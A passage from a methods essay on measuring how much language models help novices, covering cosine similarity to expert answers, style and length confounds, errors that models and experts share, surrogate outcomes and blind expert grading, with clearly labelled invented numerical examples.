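| Marketing professor | 0.794 | 0.041 | +0.026 | 0.63 |
| Shop manager | 0.753 | 0.045 | +0.028 | 0.62 |
| Alumnus | 0.806 | 0.050 | +0.044 | 0.88 |

The effects are small in raw units but considerable when standardised, because students' scores hardly vary. All three are statistically significant at the 1% level, but they come from the same student texts and the same encoder, so they are not independent confirmations.

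Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that language models "close the novice-expert gap" on such problems. But they don't report how similar the three experts' answers were to one another, so we can't tell from their similarity scores how much of the gap closed. Average similarity to the alumnus's answer was 0.784 for students with neither treatment and about 0.828 for those with ChatGPT alone. If the other two experts' answers scored 0.83 on the same measure, the students with ChatGPT had caught up, but if they scored 0.95, ChatGPT closed only about a quarter of the gap.

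Twenty master's students also graded the trial's texts for awareness and usage on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which arm a text came from. Three of them graded each text. After adjustment for starting differences, access to ChatGPT raised the score by about 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 for the control group. Without the adjustment, the rise was 0.83 points, from 2.24. So people using a rubric also rated the ChatGPT texts much higher. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), a summary for the public, describes the result as work that "looked more professional". Neither that description nor a rise in cosine similarity shows whether the advice itself improved or mainly its presentation.

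### Style and length

Every student wrote about the same shop, so topic can't explain much of the difference between the arms. Writing style might explain much of it, since a model's prose is likely to be more fluent and formal than a first-year student's.

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, measured how much style affects text embeddings. They started with Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which tells one story about a bus journey in dozens of styles, and Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many topics in one style. They used GPT-4o to rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's styles. They then measured how far the embeddings from twelve encoders spread when only topic or only style varied. Topic usually had the larger effect, but style also had an effect, and its direction differed between encoders. In an uplift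 study everyone writes on the same topic, so style accounts for a larger share of the variation.

Embeddings may also favour prose because a machine wrote it. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews evidence that embedding-based search systems can rank passages from language models above human passages with similar meaning. The same bias may not occur when an encoder compares a student's advice with an expert's, but if it does, it would inflate the model arm's score.

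Text length can greatly affect similarity scores. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and measured how similar the comments were to one another. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, average similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with one encoder and from 0.90 to 0.97 with another, but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with a third. The differences of 0.026 to 0.044 in the merchandising trial are small compared with the shifts for the first two encoders.

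Still, length is probably not the main explanation there. All students had the same target of about 180 words. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure how similar texts are. The five most like this trial had a single time point and a commercial encoder, and Liu and Shu considered none of them to be at serious risk. They reanalysed one randomised experiment in which stories written with AI help were 10% to 17% longer than the others. With all three encoders, they still found that the stories written with AI help resembled one another more, as the original study had reported.

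Randomisation supports the claim that access to the model caused the students' texts to move closer to the experts', but it can't show whether they moved closer in ideas, vocabulary or both.

More fluent writing can raise the score, and whether that is a problem depends on the study's purpose. Clear structure and exact wording help an official who has ten minutes to read a memo, so a study of how useful the memo is to that official should count style as part of the uplift. If the study is meant to test whether novices *analyse* a heat plan more as experts do, a gain in fluency is a confound, because it raises the score without any change in the analysis. Researchers should decide which of these they want to test before choosing a measure.

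### Why text controls do not isolate substance

Asirvatham and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically by re-estimating the effect of access while holding features of the text constant. They first controlled for the number of ideas and scores for three aspects of causal reasoning, then added the diversity of ideas, and finally added writing style, such as sentence length and syllables per word.

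| Outcome | No text controls | With reasoning and number of ideas | With diversity as well | With style as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to professor | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Similarity to shop manager | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Similarity to alumnus | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| Graders' score | 0.862 | 0.490 | 0.448 | 0.362 |

With all the controls, about a third of the effect on similarity and 42% of the effect on the graders' score remain. Asirvatham and colleagues take the remaining third as evidence that ChatGPT improved the solutions "above and beyond a more coherent and polished text".

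One problem with that reading is that the part that disappeared includes substance. Access to ChatGPT added about 2.3 ideas to a student's answer, and a student who proposes more of the experts' ideas has moved closer to them in content. In all three rows for similarity, at least two-thirds of the reduction came before the calculation included any measure of style. Another problem is that the part that remained may include style, because sentence length and syllable counts don't capture tone or word choice.

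The most serious problem is that ChatGPT changed the features that the researchers adjusted for. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls adjusting for such variables "almost always a bad idea". Another textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), explains that comparing people with the same value of such a variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment left the variable unchanged.

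An example with invented numbers shows why. Each arm contains six strong analysts and six weak ones. Without the model, the strong analysts write polished memos and score 0.80, and the weak ones write rough memos and score 0.70. With the model, everyone writes a polished memo and has better ideas, which add 0.04 to each score. In this example, polish itself has no effect on the score.

| | Strong analysts | Weak analysts | Average of all memos | Average of polished memos |
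|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison arm | 0.80, polished | 0.70, rough | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model arm | 0.84, polished | 0.74, polished | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The true effect is 0.04, and all of it comes from substance. But a researcher who holds polish constant by comparing the polished memos in the two arms finds an effect of −0.01. This happens because only strong analysts wrote polished memos in the comparison arm, so the adjustment compares them with a mix of strong and weak analysts who had help.

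With other numbers, the adjusted figure could be too high, so the remaining third in the merchandising trial is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the effect on substance. Random assignment supports only the unadjusted effects, which combine every kind of help.

### Diverse ideas without higher similarity

The causal training changed students' answers in ways that the similarity scores did not reflect. Among students without ChatGPT, it raised the diversity of ideas within an answer by 0.043 and the distance between a student's ideas and everyone else's by 0.018, each about half a standard deviation. Students also more often explained mechanisms and said when their advice would fail. Yet their similarity to the three experts changed by −0.001, −0.002 and −0.001, none detectably different from zero.

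A study with similarity as its only outcome would therefore have reported that the training had no effect. Whether the training made the advice better is still unclear, because some of the more unusual ideas may have been bad.

Students whose ideas differed more from other students' ideas also tended to be less similar to the experts, even when the other measured features of their texts were alike. The expert texts seem to be close to the conventional answer, so a novice with an original and excellent plan would probably lose points. Being unusual is a plausible sign of error in an estimate of deaths averted, but much weaker evidence of error in advice on how to sell sweatshirts to alumni.

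### Checks that a small study can afford

The invented study produces 96 novice memos (one from each of 24 people for each of four programmes) and 20 expert memos. These are few enough to examine in ways that would be difficult in a study of a thousand students.

The easiest check compares each memo with the expert answers for the *wrong case*. The researchers take a novice's memo on the heat plan and compute its similarity to the experts' memos on the helmet law, the measles campaign and the bed nets. Nothing specific to the heat plan can raise that score. Suppose access to the model raises similarity to the right case from 0.78 to 0.82, and similarity to the wrong cases from 0.60 to 0.63. Then 0.03 of the 0.04 gain for the right case could come from writing like an expert in general, leaving 0.01 specific to the case.

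Liu and Shu applied a similar idea to an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike after late 2022 compared with liberals'. They replaced every comment with a random one, keeping only its approximate length, and still got 81% of the original difference. Li and colleagues propose another version, in which the researcher rewrites a text to remove the quality of interest and subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's.

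A gain on the wrong cases may reflect analytic skill as well as style. Experts assessing any programme may ask what happened in places without it, and a novice who learns from the model to ask this has learned a real skill. Subtracting the wrong-case gain removes the effect of this general skill along with that of fluent prose, so researchers should report both gains as well as the difference. The merchandising trial had only one case, so this check would have required expert answers to a second one.

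Researchers can also deal with style by having a language model rewrite all the memos into one format before computing closeness. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, did this when they compared research ideas from people and from a model. In a small test after the rewriting, expert judges could tell the two apart only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) also sets the sections and word range of each idea, so that longer write-ups gain no advantage.

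Rewriting removes style from the measurement, which avoids the problem of adjusting for it afterwards. The expert memos need rewriting too. However, the rewriting model may alter the content. If it repairs a muddled argument, it helps the comparison arm more and makes the uplift look smaller. Si and colleagues had a team member check every human proposal by hand, and someone who doesn't know the arms could do the same for 116 memos. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing what automated scoring systems respond to, handles a related problem. It compares a rewritten text with a rewrite of that rewrite, never with the original, so the side effects of rewriting fall on both sides and cancel out.

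Researchers should also use a second embedding model, which costs almost nothing to run. It should come from a different developer than the first, especially if the first was made by the chatbot's developer, as in the merchandising trial. Since embedding models use different scales, researchers should compare standardised effects rather than raw differences. An effect that appears with only one model is too unreliable to report as a finding. Even if it appears with both, the models may share a weakness, as did the four that Blair and colleagues tested on opposite opinions.

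For that reason, people should also code the memos with the checklist of expert points. At five minutes a memo, 96 memos take one coder eight hours. A coder can see when a memo reverses an expert's conclusion, which an encoder easily misses. If access raises cosine similarity but not the checklist score, the novices' memos most likely sound more like the experts' without making more of their points.

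### Which measure to fix in advance

A study with several outcomes is more likely to find an effect by luck. If four independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 19%. Researchers should therefore name one primary measure before the first participant starts, and treat the others as supporting evidence.

For the invented study, the best measure is the log distance between each estimate of deaths averted and the expert answer, averaged over the four programmes. Writing style does not affect this distance, it converts into a factor that is easy to understand, and the experts' own distances give a ceiling for performance. When a task produces only prose, the human-coded checklist should be the primary measure and cosine similarity the secondary one.

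The merchandising trial also used cosine similarity as a secondary measure. Its public registration, Asirvatham's *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), lists the graders' score as the primary performance measure and semantic distance from an expert solution as the secondary one. Under the registered plan, strategists with marketing expertise would write that solution, but the published paper instead has three reference answers, including one from an alumnus and one from the shop's manager.

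A plan for the invented study should specify how the primary measure combines the experts' answers, what floor it applies to answers of zero, and how it averages over programmes. The plan should also name the exact encoder used for cosine similarity, since the same memos can look nearly identical with one encoder and barely related with another.

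## When closeness to experts indicates accuracy, and when it does not

Suppose the invented study goes well, and novices with the language model give estimates of deaths averted that are closer to the experts' answer than the estimates of novices without it. The official who reads the results wants to know whether the novices also came closer to the truth. The usual argument that they did has three premises:

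1. The experts are more accurate than novices on this task.
2. The measure captures the substance of an answer.
3. The model does not move people towards the experts' own mistakes.

Therefore, the argument goes, a gain in similarity is a gain in accuracy.

Experts may not be accurate on tasks without feedback. The Allied intelligence officers who overestimated German tank production were experts. But closeness to experts can still indicate accuracy if experts are less wrong than novices. An expert evaluator knows, for instance, not to compare a hot summer with a mild one, while many novices don't. This is a good reason to expect experts to do better on most programmes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will on any particular one.

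The premise that closeness reflects substance is weakest for prose, because fluency and length can raise a memo's cosine similarity. This objection mostly doesn't apply to numbers, but a novice can still reach the experts' number through two mistakes that cancel, such as overestimating deaths without the plan and then crediting the plan with too small a share of the fall in deaths. The estimate is fine, but the same reasoning will fail on another case, which is one reason to test novices on several programmes.

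The third premise is the hardest to defend, because a language model has learned from what experts wrote and may repeat their errors. The comparison arm can find the same writing with a search engine, so these errors affect the measured uplift only if one arm repeats them more than the other. That could happen because a search returns several documents that may disagree, while a chatbot will usually offer one figure that a novice can copy in seconds. The effect on the uplift can be calculated with simple algebra.

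### The arithmetic of a shared error

A shared error is a mistake that the experts and the model make in the same direction. Let T be the true number of deaths averted, R the reference answer and X a novice's estimate. The experts' error is b = R − T and the novice's error is e = X − T, so the novice's distance from the reference is X − R = e − b. Squaring it gives

(X − R)² = e² − 2be + b²

Averaging over everyone in an arm, and writing m for the arm's mean error, gives

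average squared distance to the reference = average squared error − 2bm + b²

Now subtract the model arm's value from the comparison arm's. The b² is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

gain in closeness = gain in accuracy + 2b(m_model − m_comparison)

Here the gain in closeness is the fall in average squared distance to the reference, and the gain in accuracy is the fall in average squared error. The two gains are equal if the experts are right. However wrong the experts are, the gains are also equal if access to the model doesn't change the average estimate, as when it only makes wild guesses in both directions rarer.

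The term matters in a version of the heat plan example with different numbers. The plan actually averted 1,000 deaths, and the experts estimate 500. Every novice in the comparison arm estimates 900, and every novice in the model arm estimates 520.

| | Comparison arm | Model arm | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the reference (500) | 160,000 | 400 | 159,600 |
| Squared error (truth 1,000) | 10,000 | 230,400 | −220,400 |

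The experts' error is −500, and the novices' mean error is −480 with access and −100 without it, so the extra term is 2 × (−500) × (−380) = 380,000. Adding it to −220,400 gives 159,600, as it should. Access increased the novices' error from 100 deaths to 480, but a study that measured only closeness would report that it had brought them almost level with the experts.

The term can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the truth is still 1,000 and the reference is still 500, but novices in the comparison arm answer 600 and those in the model arm answer 950. Access to the model has cut the novices' error from 400 to 50, making them far more accurate than the experts. Yet the similarity score falls, because their distance from the reference has grown from 100 to 450. This becomes more likely the more the model outperforms the panel on the task.

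In the first example, the experts did worse than novices without the model. If the experts instead have the smaller average squared error, and access to the model moves every novice the same fraction f of the way towards the experts' answer, the novices' accuracy can't fall. A novice whose error was e without the model now has an error of (1 − f)e + fb, where b is the experts' error. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the new squared error is at most (1 − f)e² + fb², which is on average less than e².

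Even when a gain in closeness to the experts reflects a gain in accuracy, it can exaggerate the size of that gain. If the true value is 1,000, the experts estimate 500, and novices estimate 1,800 in the comparison arm and 520 in the model arm, the distance to the experts falls from 1,300 to 20, but the error falls only from 800 to 480. Better experts therefore make it more likely that a gain in closeness is also a gain in accuracy, but not that the two gains are similar in size.

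In a real study nobody knows b. Researchers know everything else in the extra term, though, because T cancels out of m_model − m_comparison and leaves the difference between the two arms' average estimates. They can therefore work out how wrong the experts would have to be for the gain in accuracy to vanish:

b at which accuracy is unchanged = gain in closeness ÷ (2 × difference in average estimates)

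In the first example, the threshold is 159,600 ÷ (2 × −380) = −210, so access made novices less accurate if the experts' answer is more than 210 deaths too low. The organisers can publish this threshold next to the result so that readers who know the field can judge whether an error of that size is plausible. The same formulas work in log10 units.

### Why more tasks help with one kind of error only

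With several programmes, each has its own expert error b and its own shift d, meaning the change that access makes to the novices' average estimate. The overall distortion is twice the average of b × d, and

average of b × d = (average b × average d) + covariance of b and d

The covariance is positive if access to the model tends to raise novices' answers where the experts' answers are too high and lower them where the experts' answers are too low.

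Suppose the experts are 0.2 log units too high on half the programmes and 0.2 too low on the other half. If access to the model raises the novices' average estimate by 0.1 on every programme, the product of that shift and the experts' error is +0.02 on half the programmes and −0.02 on the other half, so the products cancel. If access instead moves the novices' average up by 0.1 where the experts are too high and down by 0.1 where they are too low, every product is +0.02, and adding programmes makes the researcher more certain of the gain but leaves it inflated.

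Independent errors in the reference do little harm, even in a small study. The typical error of five unbiased experts is 0.13 log units, as estimated in the earlier section on expert panels. If access shifts the average estimate by 0.15, the extra term is typically about 0.04 for one programme and 0.02 for an average of four. Both are small compared with the gain in closeness of about 0.16 that would result if every novice moved from 0.60 to 0.45 log units away from the reference.

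### When agreement reveals knowledge

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask informants about a culture without knowing the right answers themselves, and need to work out whom to believe. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a mathematical model that estimates how much each person knows from how often people agree.

Each question has L possible answers, of which one is correct. A person knows the correct answer with probability D, which Romney and colleagues call competence, and otherwise guesses at random. Two people give the same answer if both know it or if luck brings them together. The share of questions on which they match is then

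M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

which rearranges to

(LM − 1)/(L − 1) = D₁D₂

The left side is the agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, and it equals the product of their competences. We can't tell from one pair which person knows more, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three competences.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Two of the students gave the same answer to 34 questions, so M was 0.85 and their corrected agreement was 0.70. According to the answer key, each had a competence of 0.80, and the product of the two competences is 0.64. Across all 41 students, competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence estimated from the key.

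This is the best case for using closeness to experts. If an expert has competence 0.7, and access to the model raises novices' competence from 0.4 to 0.6, corrected agreement with the expert rises from 0.28 to 0.42. The expert's mistakes shrink the measured gain from 0.20 to 0.14, but they can't create a measured gain when novices' competence hasn't improved.

The result holds only if people's errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know the correct answer to a question, we can't use one person's mistake to predict another's. One of the 40 questions, which asked whether the last name of the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, broke this condition. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most students answered "true", and the method reconstructed "true" as the correct answer.

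Romney and colleagues check their assumptions by testing whether a single factor explains which informants agree with each other. In their data, the largest factor was five times the size of the next. This check can detect two groups of informants who disagree, but not a mistake that almost everyone makes, because a shared mistake produces the same pattern of agreement as shared knowledge.

A model trained on expert writing threatens independence. Its training text likely includes papers and reports that the panel's members have read, and perhaps some that they wrote. If the standard method in that literature overstates how many people would have died in a summer without a heat plan, the experts will apply that method and the model will probably recommend it. A novice who follows the model will then make the same mistake as the experts for the same reason.

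The formula counts such shared mistakes as competence. Suppose a novice and an expert agree on 80 of 100 questions with four options each. Corrected agreement is 0.73, which implies a competence of 0.86 if the two are equally good. But if 20 of the 80 matching answers are shared errors, only 60 are right. At most one of the two can be right on each of the 20 questions where they differ, so they average at most 70 correct answers, which is a competence of at most 0.60 after correction for guessing.

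### Do models and experts make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence compares models with other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

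Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. Using a panel of human experts as the key would distort novices' scores in the same ways if the novices shared the panel's errors or were more accurate than the panel.

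A majority vote may not remove such errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A second model is therefore a weak check on the first. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and found that up to 37% of the claims both accepted were false. They also tested whether models from different families catch each other's mistakes. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false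 claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice tests may come from their format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended heavily on one small model. Two models that both favour the letter C will agree on some wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the options' content. An open question, such as how many deaths a plan averted, has no answer letters, so figures like 60% and 87% may not apply to it.

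Researchers running an uplift study need to know how often models and *human experts* are wrong on the same questions, which is harder to find out when no one has the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) at least compares the two on one task. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI systems of various abilities would change the risk from ransomware attacks on small businesses. Five simulated experts, all Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different personas, also made these estimates.

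The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Combining the estimates into a total widened these gaps. The experts' estimate of the increase in risk was higher than the model's, in the extreme by more than a factor of ten.

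Murray and colleagues suspect that the model's totals are too low, but they note that all the experts may be far from the true value. Novices who copied the model's answers would score well on the probabilities and badly on the quantities. Neither score would measure their accuracy, because the model and the experts could agree on the probabilities through shared knowledge or shared error, and either could be closer to the truth on the quantities. The exercise covers a single scenario, but it suggests that agreement on one part of a task is a poor guide to agreement on the next.

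Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without an answer key by presenting a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that do this must share an error. This check misses consistent errors. An expert who carefully applies a flawed method will be wrong about the heat plan without contradicting themselves, and so will a model that learned the method from the same literature.

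### What medicine learned about surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate outcome because the outcome they care about, such as death, takes years to observe. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and make the real outcome worse. Some patients have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly gave a drug or a placebo to patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to such drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, died over an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

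Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a surrogate is valid if a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for no treatment effect on the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the true outcome. The surrogate must also capture all of the treatment's effect on that outcome, so that among people with the same surrogate value, the true outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

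A correlation between closeness to experts and accuracy satisfies only the prediction requirement of Prentice's criterion. The criterion also requires that novices at the same distance from the experts be equally accurate on average, whether or not they had the model. Irregular heartbeats, for example, may well predict a higher risk of death, but if a drug also harms the heart in some other way, patients with the same heartbeat will die at different rates with and without it. Similarly, suppose that novices in an uplift study who read carefully are generally both closer to the experts and more accurate. Closeness then predicts accuracy, but the second requirement is not met if one novice reached the experts' answer by reading the case file and another, at the same distance, by copying an error that the model shares with the experts.

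Whether a surrogate is valid therefore depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Closeness to experts could likewise be a good measure of what novices gain from a statistics course but a poor one of what they gain from a chatbot.

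*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to test, because people with the same surrogate value in two arms may differ in other ways, like the writers of polished memos in the earlier example.

Many medical researchers therefore look across trials, plotting the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome, with one point per trial. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* considers this the method best suited to approving drugs. Each point compares groups formed at random, which avoids the problem of comparing selected patients. Surrogates often fail this test. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, they are usually acceptable for predicting which patients will do well, but more rarely for predicting which treatments will help.

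### Adding tasks with answers

Uplift researchers can copy this approach with validation tasks, which resemble the main task but have a correct answer that the researchers know or will learn later. On these tasks they can calculate the gains in closeness and accuracy separately and check whether one accompanies the other.

Health programmes tested in randomised trials are good candidates for the invented study. If a trial gave bed nets to some villages and not to others, the difference in deaths is a direct but inexact estimate of the programme's effect. Participants and experts would get the case file without the result. The result should be unpublished, or newer than the model's training data and out of reach of a web search. Otherwise, participants in the model arm might just retrieve it.

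Researchers can also measure the experts' error on a validation task, which lets them calculate the extra term in the decomposition. The table shows made-up results, in log10 units, for four such tasks.

| Validation task | Experts' error (b) | Shift in novices' average estimate (d) | Extra term (2bd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera vaccine | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Water chlorination | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
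| Vitamin A supplements | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Bed nets | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.06 |

On three of the four tasks, access moved novices in the direction of the experts' mistake. The extra term averages 0.03, even though the experts' errors average close to zero and the panel looks unbiased. If the average gain in closeness is 0.05, accuracy improved by only 0.02. A researcher who saw this would have good reason to distrust a gain in closeness on the heat plan.

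Forecasting questions are another source of answers. Nobody knows the answers while the participants are working, so neither a search engine nor a model can retrieve them, and well-chosen questions can be scored within weeks. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an uplift study of this kind with 991 people. In November 2023, the participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a stock index, the number of flights worldwide and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean.

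Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a new model. The researchers instructed it to follow good forecasting practice in one group, and to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before in the other. The comparison group had a weaker model instructed not to forecast, so the trial measured uplift over a poor chatbot rather than over no chatbot.

Average error was 0.89 in the comparison arm, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the good one's. It overestimated Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, for example, yet its users' average error on that question was 0.68, about the same as the comparison arm's 0.71. So users do not necessarily adopt a model's mistakes, at least when the mistakes are that large. They may find it harder to spot the error in a plausible estimate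 that is 30% too low.

One question, about Bitcoin's computing power, also had a large effect on the trial's results. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had no panel of experts forecasting the same six quantities, so they could not test whether gains in closeness to experts tracked gains in accuracy.

### Rewarding forecasters for matching one another

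*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) came nearer to such a test. Its method rewards forecasters for predicting what a separate group of good forecasters will say. This suits questions that no one can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent.

To measure how much accuracy is lost when forecasters are rewarded for closeness to experts, researchers used ten questions whose answers would later be known, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first competed for prizes for accuracy. The second competed for prizes for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The third could win prizes only by lottery.

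| What the prize rewarded | Median score, best guesses (lower is better) | Median score, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who aimed at the panel made best guesses that were as accurate as those of people who aimed at the truth. They did slightly worse on the measure that used the full range of each forecast, but still better than the lottery group.

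The result is better evidence for giving people the goal of matching experts than for using closeness to experts as a measure of uplift. The participants could not see the panel's forecasts, so their best strategy was to work out the answer. The panel's members had proven records, which no evaluator of heat plans has. The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased and independent of the others' given the truth, which rules out shared errors. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a later paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, presents reciprocal scoring as a supplement to objective measures of accuracy.

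Karger and colleagues also worry that forecasters might all settle on an answer that is easy to find, such as the result of a quick web search, because each expects the others to do the same. A chatbot makes such an answer even easier to find. The invented study should therefore ask participants for their best estimate of the truth and offer no prize for matching the panel, because a novice who wanted the prize could ask the model what experts would say.

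### How far a validation result carries

Chance is one limit, because it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to the newsletter article *the forecasting proficiency test*. A comparison of two arms needs fewer questions because it pools many people, but a handful of tasks can't establish how closeness to experts and accuracy are related. Researchers can add ten-minute estimation tasks, but these are less like a 90-minute evaluation.

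They should also compare the sizes of the two gains, not which of them is statistically significant. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials, which detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but on deaths only 37% of the time. So even when a surrogate is valid, trials will often detect an effect on it without detecting one on the true outcome.

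Adding validation tasks doesn't solve the problem that tasks with answers differ from tasks without them. Experts get feedback on questions that have answers, and over the years this removes some of the mistakes they share, but nobody has corrected their mistakes about what would have happened without a national heat plan. Validation tasks are therefore likely to make the panel look more accurate, and shared errors look rarer, than they are on the programmes the study is about.

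Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, describe the missing condition in a related setting, where a model's simulated responses stand in for those of human participants. The condition, which they call comparability, is that the relation between surrogate and true outcome must be the same where researchers measured it and where they apply it. In data from real experiments, the model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and adjusting them with human data closed the gap. But they argue that researchers generally cannot verify comparability for a new treatment without observing the human outcome. For the heat plan, the corresponding outcome is the number of deaths averted, so that check is impossible.

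Closeness to experts can also stop indicating accuracy when the model changes. If the next version raises doubts about the standard method for estimating summer deaths, it may move novices' answers away from the experts' and closer to the truth. Researchers who rely on validation results from the old version would then record the improvement as a decline.

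## Blind grading by experts as an alternative outcome

A novice who gives a better answer than the experts loses points on any similarity score. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking experts to judge the novices' work instead of comparing it with the experts' own.

Suppose a novice's memo on the heat plan argues that some of the people saved in August would have died by October anyway, so the number of deaths averted overstates the years of life gained. If none of the five experts thought of this, the memo gets no credit for it on a checklist of expert points. A grader who reads the memo can see that the argument is good and credit it.

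Researchers can have judges score each answer against a written rubric, or they can use a pairwise preference test, in which a judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. Rubric scores can show that the answers in both arms are poor, which a preference can't. But judges can state a preference even when they would struggle to write down what makes an answer good.

Researchers usually report preferences as a win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins. If access to the model makes no difference, memos from the model arm should win 50% of the time against memos from the comparison arm. If memo quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both arms, a win rate of 60% corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.36, and 75% to about 0.95.

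A rubric that lists specific points can bring back the problem of similarity. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, describe how the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) grades models' plans for laboratory work, and warn that a valid approach missing from the rubric gets a low score. A general criterion, such as "weighs other explanations for the fall in deaths", lets graders credit an argument that nobody expected, but they will disagree more because it relies more on their judgment.

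### Blinding, training and agreement between graders

Graders who know which memos came from the model arm may mark them up or down according to what they think of AI. The organisers should therefore remove names and formatting and shuffle both arms' memos together. They should also mix in the 20 expert memos, to show what grades expert work earns on the same rubric. The five experts who wrote those memos should not be graders, since someone who has just written about the heat plan may mark other memos by how closely they resemble their own.

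Even then, a grader may recognise a chatbot's prose. To check for this, the organisers can ask graders to guess each memo's arm after scoring it. If the two arms are the same size, graders who guess at random will be right about half the time. A higher rate suggests that they could recognise the chatbot's prose, although they may also guess correctly because they assume that the better memos had help.

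Graders need practice on answers that are not part of the study. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with physicians in which three graders first scored answers from ten pilot participants separately, then met to settle their differences. In the trial itself, two of the three graded each case and discussed any pair of scores that differed by more than 10%.

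Having at least two graders per answer also lets researchers measure how much the grades depend on who gave them, commonly with the intraclass correlation.

| Memo | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

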